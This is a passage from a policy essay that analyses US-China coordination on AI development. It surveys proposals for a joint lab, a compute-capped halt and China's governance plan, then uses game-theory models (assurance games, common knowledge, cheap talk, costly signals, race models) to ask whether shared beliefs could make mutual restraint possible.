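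Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, and argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, replies that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have the United States pause AI research to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which is more time than any American lead could provide.

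Amodei considers the fourth level unlikely because compliance would be extremely difficult to verify. According to Anthropic, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped.

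### A joint laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that arms control is the wrong approach to AI. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medical discoveries it might have made. The paper prefers that the two countries share AI. An AI model is software, so one country can give the other a copy at almost no cost and still have its own.

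A simple promise to share would be hard to believe, since either country could develop a better model in secret and hand over a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a single laboratory. Both governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would hire the best researchers from both countries. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split *inference compute*, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

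The idea is that neither side has to worry about a secret rival as long as the joint laboratory is the best in the world. But either government could copy everything the laboratory learned and add its own improvements, so its private model would always be slightly better than the shared one. To rule that out, each side would still need to know how many chips the other had and how it was using them. The equal split would also be a very large concession by the United States, which has far more computing power.

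### A halt to superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote the most detailed and most demanding of these proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want governments to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft puts the United States and China in charge of a coalition, as the first members of an executive council that could later admit others.

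The agreement would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a company could not train it again under these rules. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. Better algorithms also get more capability from the same amount of computation, so the council could change the limits later.

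Verification starts with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would move them into monitored facilities. It would also track new chips as they left the factory, which is feasible because so few companies make them. Monitors would then check whether each facility was running existing models or training new ones.

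Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide, but a developer could break the 10²⁴-operation limit with far fewer. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 12 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find quite small clusters or accept that they would miss some.

The draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. The coalition would rely on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this ban, because monitoring electricity use wouldn't reveal that a researcher has a new idea for an algorithm. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, since a better algorithm could make even permitted training runs dangerous.

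The coalition would respond to cheating with sanctions and visa bans, and if necessary by disrupting the offending project. These penalties might work against a small country, but they are less convincing against the United States or China, which would lead the coalition. If China cheated, the United States could resume its own development or try to sabotage China's, and the agreement would probably not survive either response.

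Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and forgo some of the benefits of AI. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and offer a version that governments could introduce in stages. But they think a weaker plan would not be enough. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement in other countries would gain perhaps a couple of years.

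### China's proposals

The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has different priorities. It gives the United Nations a central role and emphasizes helping developing countries build and use AI. It also supports open-source development and common technical standards. On safety, it calls for risk testing and for countries to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. These measures overlap with the American proposals for a hotline and shared tests. At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to base in Shanghai.

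The plan does not cap training or automated research, so it needs little verification, and a country that ignored it would gain little. This makes it easy for many governments to support, but it would not do what Amodei or MIRI want.

The two sides also disagree about who should decide. After Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry said that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution on their own, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* (2026). MIRI's council would at least give China an equal seat, whereas Amodei wants democracies to negotiate but also to coordinate and extend their lead. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep the Chinese organisation separate from bilateral talks so that the talks stay technical.

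Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the newspaper that the two countries agree that AI should be safe but disagree about how to balance safety against development and who writes the rules. He recommends starting with limited, verifiable risks that neither side wants, which is close to Amodei's first level. Chinese officials might well support a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons if it came without new chip controls. Leicht and Singer think Beijing may also become less opposed to a slowdown if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

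### Why specific proposals are easier to remember

A general call for the United States and China to cooperate on AI leaves officials to work out what to do. If the proposal is a hotline, they can ask which office would answer it, what it would cost and whether the other government has agreed. A hotline also has a short name and a familiar precedent, so officials are more likely to think of it during a crisis.

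A specific proposal also helps two governments know that they mean the same thing. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how differently American experts interpreted the dialogue that the presidents agreed to in May 2026. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with red lines on cyber operations and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted only an exchange of technical practices. Officials in Beijing and Washington could likewise both favour cooperation and still be wrong about what the other would accept.

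Calls for pacing have had the same problem. Sinha notes that three chief executives endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours without naming a rate of progress. IFP thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the danger compromise. Someone who doubts AI will ever cross a threshold gives up little by agreeing to act if it does.

Researchers can measure how often people hear about these options, compared with the race, by counting mentions. Imbrie, Dunham and colleagues at CSET made a partial count in *Mainframes* (2020), using more than 4,000 English-language articles from a seven-year period. The number of articles that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. Those articles appeared before ChatGPT and almost all the proposals above. A newer count could compare mentions of an AI race with mentions of particular options, such as a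 hotline or a limit on training, separately in American and Chinese official texts.

Specific proposals give opponents something to attack. China's state-run Global Times criticised Amodei's essay for its many provisions aimed at holding China back, and could cite the chip restrictions as an example. The essay made a joint speed limit easier to imagine, but Chinese readers first encountered the idea alongside a plan to keep their country behind.

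## How can common knowledge of an option change what a rival does?

Even if officials in Washington and Beijing have all heard of a joint speed limit on AI, and both governments would like one, they might still race. Slowing down is risky, and a government will do it only if it thinks the other is likely to slow down too. Talk about the limit could therefore change what a government does by changing what it expects the other to do.

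### A small game

In this example, the US and Chinese governments each decide once whether to restrain their AI development or race, without seeing the other's decision. The payoffs below are invented numbers that measure how much each government likes each outcome, with Washington's listed first.

| | Beijing restrains | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Washington races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

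If Washington were sure that Beijing would show restraint, it would do the same, because it would get 4 instead of 3. If it were sure that Beijing would race, it would race too, because it would get 2 instead of 0. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. They also call it a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or catch something smaller alone.

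Let *p* be the probability Washington assigns to Beijing showing restraint. If Washington shows restraint, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. If it races, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means Washington must think Beijing is at least 2/3 likely to show restraint.

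If Washington puts the chance that Beijing will restrain itself at 60 percent, restraint has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6. Washington therefore races, even though it likes joint restraint best and thinks Beijing will probably restrain itself. At 70 percent, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so Washington restrains itself. Its interests are the same in both cases, and only its estimate of what Beijing will do has changed. If talk of cooperation changes decisions in the way Sourbut hopes, it probably does so by raising this estimate.

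If racing alone is instead worth 5, perhaps because it brings a lasting advantage, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then averages 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. Restraint does at least as well only if 4*p* ≥ 2 + 3*p*, which is impossible because *p* would have to be at least 2 and a probability can't exceed 1. Washington would race even if it were certain of Beijing's restraint, because it would get 5 instead of 4.

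Verification, by contrast, makes restraint more attractive. If the lone racer's payoff is again 3, but each government can detect the other's racing early enough to respond, restraining alone is less harmful, and its payoff might rise from 0 to 1.5. Restraint then averages 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 2.5*p*, while racing still averages 2 + *p*. The threshold falls to 1/3, so Washington can do better on average by restraining even if it thinks Beijing will probably race.

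Talk might raise a government's confidence, while verification lowers the confidence it needs, so the two can partly substitute for each other. The next section covers which payoffs best describe the real United States and China.

### What makes a choice obvious

The assurance game has two stable outcomes, one in which both governments show restraint and one in which both race. In either case, neither government gains by switching alone, so each needs something besides the payoffs to work out which outcome to expect.

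The option could be what Schelling called a *focal point*, like the obvious meeting place that his separated couple both think of. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes another of his examples, from 1960, in which two partners each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they say the same thing. The prize is the same either way, so they too have to rely on whichever choice stands out. Restraint stands out in the AI game because both governments like it best. But if officials in both capitals have heard for years that they are in a race, each may expect the other to race. This could happen even if the race narrative convinces no one that racing is a good idea.

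Beijing has the same payoffs as Washington, so it restrains itself only if it thinks Washington is at least 2/3 likely to do the same. Washington therefore has to consider what Beijing expects of Washington, and then what Beijing thinks Washington expects of Beijing. A serious doubt at any level can spread to the levels below it, but common knowledge removes the doubt at every level.

Common knowledge involves an endless chain of the form "he knows that I know that he knows," but people can have it without thinking through every step. David Lewis explained how in *Convention* (1969), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning. Suppose a scientist tells both presidents, in the same room, that inspectors can now detect secret training runs. Each president hears the announcement, sees that the other hears it, and knows that the other can draw the same conclusion from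 it. Those facts imply every step in the chain.

On Lewis's account, the presidents must share enough background to interpret the announcement the same way. If one hears "speed limit" as a safety measure and the other hears it as a plan to hold his country back, they don't gain common knowledge of a shared option, even though both witnessed the announcement. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because beliefs shared in this way may be false. A false common belief could start the self-fulfilling race that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

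Robert Aumann, a mathematician and game theorist, gave a precise definition of common knowledge in 1976. Each person's information sorts the possible worlds, meaning all the ways the world might be, into groups. She can tell one group from another but can't tell apart the worlds within a group. She knows a fact if it is true in every world in the group that contains the actual one. We can test whether two people have common knowledge of the fact by starting at the actual world and repeatedly moving to any world that at least one of them can't distinguish from the current one. The fact is common knowledge if it is true in every world we can reach this way, however many moves it takes.

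In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe shows how easily such a chain arises. Two co-workers, a man and a woman, get separated on a crowded bus, and a friend shouts from the pavement that they should both join her for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. The man sees his co-worker look up at the shout, but can't tell whether she has seen him. Both heard the invitation, and he knows that she heard it, but he doesn't know whether she knows that he did, so he stays on the bus.

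Chwe argues that ceremonies, rallies and broadcasts solve this problem because they let people in an audience know what the others know. Advertisers pay for this shared knowledge too. They often pay more per viewer to advertise on popular television programmes, and most advertisements during the Super Bowl, America's most-watched sports event, are for goods that people want more if others want them too. For example, someone deciding whether to see a film may care that millions of others have just watched the same trailer.

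An option can be salient to everyone without being common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who each look through a gap in the curtains and see someone vandalising their courtyard, without knowing that the others are looking too. An event becomes common knowledge only if it is *publicly* salient, meaning that people notice it and also notice that others can see it. A think tank report that officials in Washington and Beijing read separately is like the vandalism, whereas a joint announcement by the two presidents is more like a shout on a bus where all the passengers can see each other.

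### Why many private assurances can fall short

Governments often prefer to deal with each other in private, but even many private messages may not achieve what a public announcement would. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) presents a case in which they don't, and its argument carries over to the AI game.

Suppose racing alone is equally likely to be worth 5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, or 3, which makes it an assurance game. Only Washington finds out which. If it is an assurance game, Washington's computer automatically sends a message to tell Beijing. Beijing's computer automatically confirms receipt, Washington's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The computers send about 100 messages on average, and each government can see how many its own computer sent.

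1. Washington learns that racing alone is worth 5. Its computer sends nothing, and Washington races whatever it expects of Beijing.
2. Beijing receives no message. It is about 99 percent sure that there was none to receive, and that Washington is racing, so Beijing races.
3. Washington's computer sends a message and receives no confirmation. Either the message got lost or the confirmation did. A lost message is slightly more likely, since Beijing could only confirm a message that arrived. So there is a slightly better than even chance that Beijing received nothing and is racing. Washington needs a 2/3 chance of Beijing's restraint and has less than 1/2. It races, although it knows that this is an assurance game.
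4. Beijing's computer receives the message, confirms it and hears nothing more. Its confirmation probably got lost, and if so, Washington is racing for the reason just given. Beijing races too.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next message, and to every message after that.

After 50 messages, both governments know that joint restraint would be best for both, and each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still race. In Aumann's terms, one government can't distinguish a world with 50 messages from one with 49, the other can't distinguish 49 from 48, and the chain continues down to a world with no messages, where the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

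Rubinstein himself pointed out that we wouldn't expect people to behave this way. Most would surely trust each other after 17 confirmations, and probably after two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to explain the discrepancy. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed that if sending or reading messages is burdensome, players don't start the long exchanges that cause the problem, or they ignore them. Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge that they are both perfectly rational. If one player thinks the other is likely enough to cooperate even against its own interest, a few messages are enough.

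The outcome also depends on the payoffs. With early detection, restraint is worthwhile for a government if there is at least a 1/3 chance that the other will show restraint too. At step 3, Washington still sees almost a 1/2 chance that Beijing will, so it can show restraint, and the argument stops there. Early detection would therefore make private diplomacy more effective as well as restraint safer.

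The route that the messages take also matters. Confirmations are part of the problem, because a missing one suggests that something went wrong. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that if there are no replies, one message can be enough. In the AI game, Washington would be 99 percent sure that its message had arrived and could choose restraint on that basis. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) gets a similar result with a mediator who informs both sides in the same way, provided that messages seldom fail. But *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's problem persists under more realistic timing, and also arises in larger groups whose members meet in public but never all together. These results favour a joint announcement, or a neutral body that reports to both governments at once, over a long series of private reassurances.

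### Small doubts favour the safer choice

Doubts about the payoffs can be as damaging as doubts about the messages. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed this in 1993 with models they called *global games*, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error of its own.

In their example, as told in Morris and Shin (2000), *Global Games*, two investors each decide whether to invest. An investor who stays out gets 0. One who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if the other does not, where θ (theta) measures how good the opportunity is. If θ is above 1, each should invest whatever the other does, and if it is below 0, each should stay out. If θ is between 0 and 1, each should invest only if the other is likely enough to invest.

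The AI game has the same structure, with restraint in place of investment. In the original assurance game, a government that restrains instead of racing gains 1 if the other restrains (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 if the other races (0 instead of 2). Dividing both by 3 gives the investors' payoffs when θ is 1/3, a gain of 1/3 and a loss of 2/3. With early detection, the gain is still 1 but the loss falls to 0.5, which corresponds to a θ of 2/3.

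Now suppose that each government estimates θ with a small error and doesn't see the other's estimate. A government whose estimate is below 0 races. One whose estimate is just above 0 would restrain only if it were almost certain that the other would too. But the other's estimate is as likely to be below its own as above it, so it puts the chance of the other's restraint at only about 1/2 and races as well. The same argument then applies to a government just above this new boundary, and the range of estimates at which governments race keeps growing until it reaches 1/2, where an even chance of the other's restraint is enough. Governments whose estimates are above 1 always restrain, and similar reasoning extends the range of restraint down to 1/2.

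Each government ends up acting as if the other were equally likely to restrain or race. The safer choice, which game theorists call *risk-dominant*, is the one that does better under that assumption. In the original game, restraint is worth 2 on average and racing 2.5, so both governments race. Early detection raises the value of restraint to 2.75 and leaves racing at 2.5, so both restrain.

Surprisingly, this happens however small the errors are. Even governments that have excellent intelligence and both know they are in an assurance game will race in the original version, as long as neither can be sure exactly what the other has concluded. Morris and Shin describe this as a "grain of doubt" with large consequences, and note that van Damme linked it to Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which each side may strike because it fears that the other is about to. Morris and Shin don't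 assume that anyone reasons through all the steps. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, makes the same decision.

Public information can break this pattern. If both governments see the same report, it affects both what each thinks of the situation and what each expects the other to do. Morris and Shin call the extra effect a *publicity multiplier*. They suggest it explains why financial markets react so strongly to central bank announcements of things everyone already knew, and why a conference call with hundreds of traders moves prices more than giving each trader the same briefing separately. If the public information is accurate enough relative to each side's private information, joint restraint and joint racing can both be stable again. A credible public finding about the danger of racing might therefore make restraint possible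 in a game where private knowledge of the same danger would not.

The multiplier also applies to bad news. In the model, an unfavourable public signal makes both players more cautious because each worries about how the other will react. This happens even if their private information is so accurate that they hardly use the public signal to judge the opportunity. When a president says on television that the two countries are in a race, officials in both capitals might know that this is wrong and still expect the other side to act as if it were true.

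### Why a promise proves little

Even if both governments would prefer joint restraint, promising it to each other may not help. Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise gives the listener no information. He used a game that the economist Gary Charness later tested in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000). In this game, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both are cautious. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the cautious player gets 8.

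The objection applies to the AI game too. When Washington plans to restrain, it gets 4 if Beijing restrains and 0 if Beijing races. When Washington plans to race, it gets 3 if Beijing restrains and 2 if Beijing races. Washington does better in both cases if Beijing restrains, so it would promise restraint whatever its plans, as long as a promise might help. Beijing therefore learns nothing about those plans from the promise. A promise would be informative if the two sides were only trying to meet somewhere. Someone who says she will be at the café has no reason to lie, because she gains nothing by sending her friend to the wrong place.

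The game theorist John Harsanyi had used both joint benefit and risk dominance to predict which outcome players would choose, but Aumann's argument convinced him to drop joint benefit. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would help anyway. They point out that a promise can be *self-committing*, meaning that a speaker who expects to be believed has a reason to keep it. If Washington expects Beijing to believe its promise and show restraint, Washington gets 4 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it.

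Farrell adds that Aumann is right to ignore a government's words if it decided to race before choosing them. If it speaks before deciding, its statement may affect its own decision as well as the listener's. Charness found that laboratory participants behaved much as Farrell suggested. But a promise can't be self-committing if racing alone is worth 5, because the speaker would then gain most by being believed and racing anyway.

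The value of a promise depends on what the listener is unsure about. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish *mistrust*, uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, from *misunderstanding*, uncertainty about what the adversary believes. Open discussion might clear up a misunderstanding between two governments that both know they are in an assurance game. It helps much less if Beijing suspects that Washington would most like to race while China holds back, since a government with that preference would also talk about cooperation.

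### Paying to be believed

A government can try to overcome mistrust by doing something that an untrustworthy government would be unwilling to do. Game theorists call this a *costly signal*. Kydd (2000), *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains Kydd's model with two types of government. In the AI game, a benign government would have the payoffs of the original assurance game. A hostile one would get 4 for racing alone and 3 for joint restraint, the reverse of a benign government's payoffs for those outcomes, so it would always prefer to race. Each government knows its own type and thinks there is only a 1/4 chance that the other is benign. If they played once, even two benign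 governments would race, because 1/4 is below the 2/3 they would need to choose restraint.

Suppose instead that they play twice. The first round is a limited step with a third of the stakes, such as a short pause in one kind of training. Before the second round, each government sees what the other did. If benign governments restrain in the first round and hostile ones race, two benign governments will recognise each other and both restrain in the second. If either government is hostile, both will race in the second.

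A benign government that restrains in the first round has a 1/4 chance of meeting another benign one and getting 4/3 now and 4 later. It has a 3/4 chance of meeting a hostile one and getting 0 now and 2 later. Working out the other cases in the same way gives these averages over both rounds:

| | Restrains in the first round | Races in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign government** | 2.83 | 2.75 |
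| **Hostile government** | 2.75 | 2.83 |

Each type of government does better by revealing whether it is hostile. A hostile government could show restraint in the first round to trick the other into doing the same in the second, but it would give up slightly more than it could expect to gain.

With the payoffs used here, this works only if the first step is worth between about 29 and 40 percent of the second. If the first step were worth only a tenth of the second, a hostile government would restrain itself at first and race at the second step, which is the feigned restraint that worries Patell and Guest. If the two steps were worth the same, a benign government would be too frightened to restrain itself at the first.

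Yoder and Haynes report that in Kydd's model, some suitable level of stakes always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. Benign and hostile governments lose equally when the other side exploits them, but only hostile ones prefer exploiting the other side to cooperating with it, so benign ones are always somewhat more willing to take the risk. Offensive realists, who think states have to assume the worst about each other, reply that the right conditions seldom occur in practice. The AI example gives them some support. If the chance that the other side is benign falls from 1/4 to 1/10, the range of suitable stakes shrinks to between about 10.5 and 11.8 percent, and a real government would have to choose stakes within it without knowing the other's payoffs. In a laboratory test, Yoder and Haynes found that such signals helped, but less than the model predicts.

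The rival also has to see the sacrifice, because a company or government that quietly cancels a training run gives up the run without sending a signal.

### Whose knowledge matters

Many people have to act before either the United States or China exercises restraint, and they may know different things. So far, we have simplified by treating "Washington" and "Beijing" as single players.

Leaders can gain common knowledge of an option most easily, because two people in a room can see each other listening. They don't need newspapers to discuss it first. If two presidents could settle the matter by themselves, a frank conversation would do more than a long public discussion in the press. But each would still have to wonder whether the other's government would carry out the agreement.

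Ministries carry out most policy. If the presidents alone know that restraint is a real option, officials will keep writing export rules and intelligence assessments as though it were not, and the other country will see the results. Beijing may have learned more from the American chip rules that came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting than from the meeting itself. Officials who might answer a hotline or receive inspectors would also need to know that their counterparts had permission to cooperate.

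Companies have a harder problem because there are more of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chwe's model of people deciding whether to join a revolt, which applies equally well to AI companies. Suppose there are four companies, and each would slow down if at least three of the four did, including itself. Arrange them in a square, so that each knows the intentions of its two neighbours but not those of the company in the opposite corner. Every company then knows that three companies, including itself, are willing to slow down, yet none does. The first company knows that its neighbour is willing, but that neighbour doesn't know the intentions of the company opposite it and may be unable to count on a third participant, so the first company can't count on the neighbour.

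If three of the companies all know each other's intentions, and know that they do, those three can slow down together, even if the total number of conversations is no greater. This suggests that a series of two-way talks could fail to get any company to slow down, even if all were willing, when one meeting of three would have been enough. If the American companies would slow down only alongside their Chinese competitors, companies from both countries might have to attend that meeting.

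Companies can also make leaders more believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* presents a model in which firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. In the right conditions, a leader who intends to cooperate can then show it just by saying so. An AI company would be making such a change if it cancelled a chip order because its country's president had promised joint restraint. But after several years of talk about an AI race, the company might not take the promise seriously enough to cancel the order.

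The public matters less directly, since voters don't decide when to train a model. But public discussion reaches more of the officials, engineers and investors whose cooperation a leader would need. Common knowledge within one country doesn't automatically extend to the other. If every official in Washington has read the same article about a joint speed limit, they can all assume their colleagues know the idea. Officials in Beijing may have read it too, but still not know whether anyone in Washington took it seriously.

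## Do the two countries' interests leave room for beliefs to matter?

Talk about a joint limit on AI might convince each government that the other will show restraint. But in a prisoner's dilemma both would race anyway, so that belief could change what they do only if their payoffs are closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also shows it. Researchers who have modelled the race disagree about which game fits better.

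### The prize and the risk

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model, built at the think tank RAND, in which two countries each choose to develop AGI at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to get there first. That country receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because catastrophe becomes more likely. Two countries at the same pace have equal chances of winning, but a country at the baseline pace has only a probability *x*, below 1/2, of beating one that accelerates.

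A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average but loses *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c* and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 1/4, the gain is 2, so the game becomes an assurance game once *c* exceeds 2.

The same payoffs determine how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Accelerating gains it 2 whatever the rival does, but holding back avoids the cost *c* only if the rival also holds back. Restraint is worthwhile if *c* times the probability that the rival holds back is at least 2. If *c* is 3, the country needs to be 2/3 sure of its rival, and if *c* is 8, it needs to be only 1/4 sure. If *c* is 1.5, accelerating is better even when the rival is certain to hold back, so talk about cooperation can't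 help.

A blog post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a similar comparison using the probability that the winner loses control of its AI. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes an assurance game once that probability exceeds 10 percent. If losing control is only as bad as winning is good, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But they run companies, and the officials who would negotiate with China may think the probability is much lower.

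### When knowing more makes things worse

An older model suggests that some kinds of openness are dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

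With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. When teams know they are almost level, each can see that being slightly less cautious than the other would win it the race, so both keep reducing their caution until they are taking large risks.

Halving the enmity reduces the last two figures to about 19 and 23 percent. An exception to the pattern is that when enmity is low and capability counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

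This result doesn't refute Sourbut, who wants each side to learn about the other's willingness to cooperate, because the teams in the model learn only about capabilities and can't agree to stop. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects, and warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. But it is difficult to learn about a rival's intentions without learning about its progress. American and Chinese experts who compared safety tests might discover that their models were nearly equal in capability. If the talks then failed to produce a limit, both governments would have a new reason to hurry.

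### Four possible outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend this model in a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. They let two governments choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and they allow a disaster to be much worse than defeat. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, while pausing carries none. The result depends on four quantities:

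- the *capability gap* between the leader and the follower
- the *winner's advantage*, from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything
- the *cost of losing control*, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- *technological uncertainty*, which makes the race less predictable

The model has four possible outcomes. In Preemption, both governments race, and in Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. Trust is an assurance game, in which each government prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it expects the other to race. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-take-all race with low uncertainty. In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both governments make the same choice.

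| Cost of losing control | Equal rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Trust is the only outcome in which changed expectations could move both governments from racing to pausing. Between equal rivals, it covers costs from about 1.6 to 8.9, which leaves a lot of room for beliefs to matter. Doubling the uncertainty lowers this range to about 0.8 to 2.2, so much lower costs would be enough to make governments pause without needing to trust each other.

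A clear lead makes a joint pause certain if the cost of a catastrophe is 5, but impossible if it is 3. A follower that is far behind will probably lose anyway, and in this model its recklessness does harm only if it wins, so it risks little by racing. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, calls Amodei's essay "a Subversion document" because Amodei expects China to keep racing and wants to hold it back with export controls. Sinha argues that Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. The formulas support Sinha, since a wider gap means the cost of a catastrophe must be higher before the follower would agree to pause.

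However, the model makes pausing look better than it probably would be. It assumes that if both governments pause, one of them still eventually wins and its superintelligence is perfectly safe. A real pause might only reduce the risk, which would make it less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also assume that losing control would be equally bad for both governments, and leave the case where the governments disagree about how bad it would be to future work.

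### Arguments from shared interests

Two other works argue for cooperation without a formal model. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) think AI competition is a stag hunt because many people can use the same AI model at once, although its owner can shut some of them out. The "stag" is partly the commercial benefit of AI and partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating a crisis.

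If this account of the payoffs is right, more trust could make a large difference. But it leaves out the possibility of a decisive prize or of a country cheating. Although two countries can use the same model, they can't both be ahead, so if officials care most about being ahead, the game may be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race endangers the United States in three ways: China could overtake it, the race could lead to war, or people could lose control of superintelligence. They assume that China is not yet determined to race, and conclude that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding one. But this shared interest doesn't guarantee that they are in an assurance game, because the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather both hold back than both race.

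Of the three dangers, losing control gives a country the clearest reason to hold back once it is sure its rival will too, because even a country racing alone could lose control of the AI it builds. The danger of being overtaken gives it no such reason, because that danger disappears once the rival stops.

### How talk changes the payoffs

Roussel and colleagues point out that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive. So talk can affect a decision in a second way, by changing how large the prize or the danger appears, even if neither government changes its view of the other.

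In the RAND example with a *c* of 3, a government that is 2/3 sure its rival will hold back also holds back. Suppose officials keep hearing that the winner of the race will dominate the world, and so come to value winning at 18 instead of 10. The gain from accelerating rises from 2 to 4, which is more than *c*, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The race narrative can therefore make cooperation impossible even if no one comes to trust the rival less.

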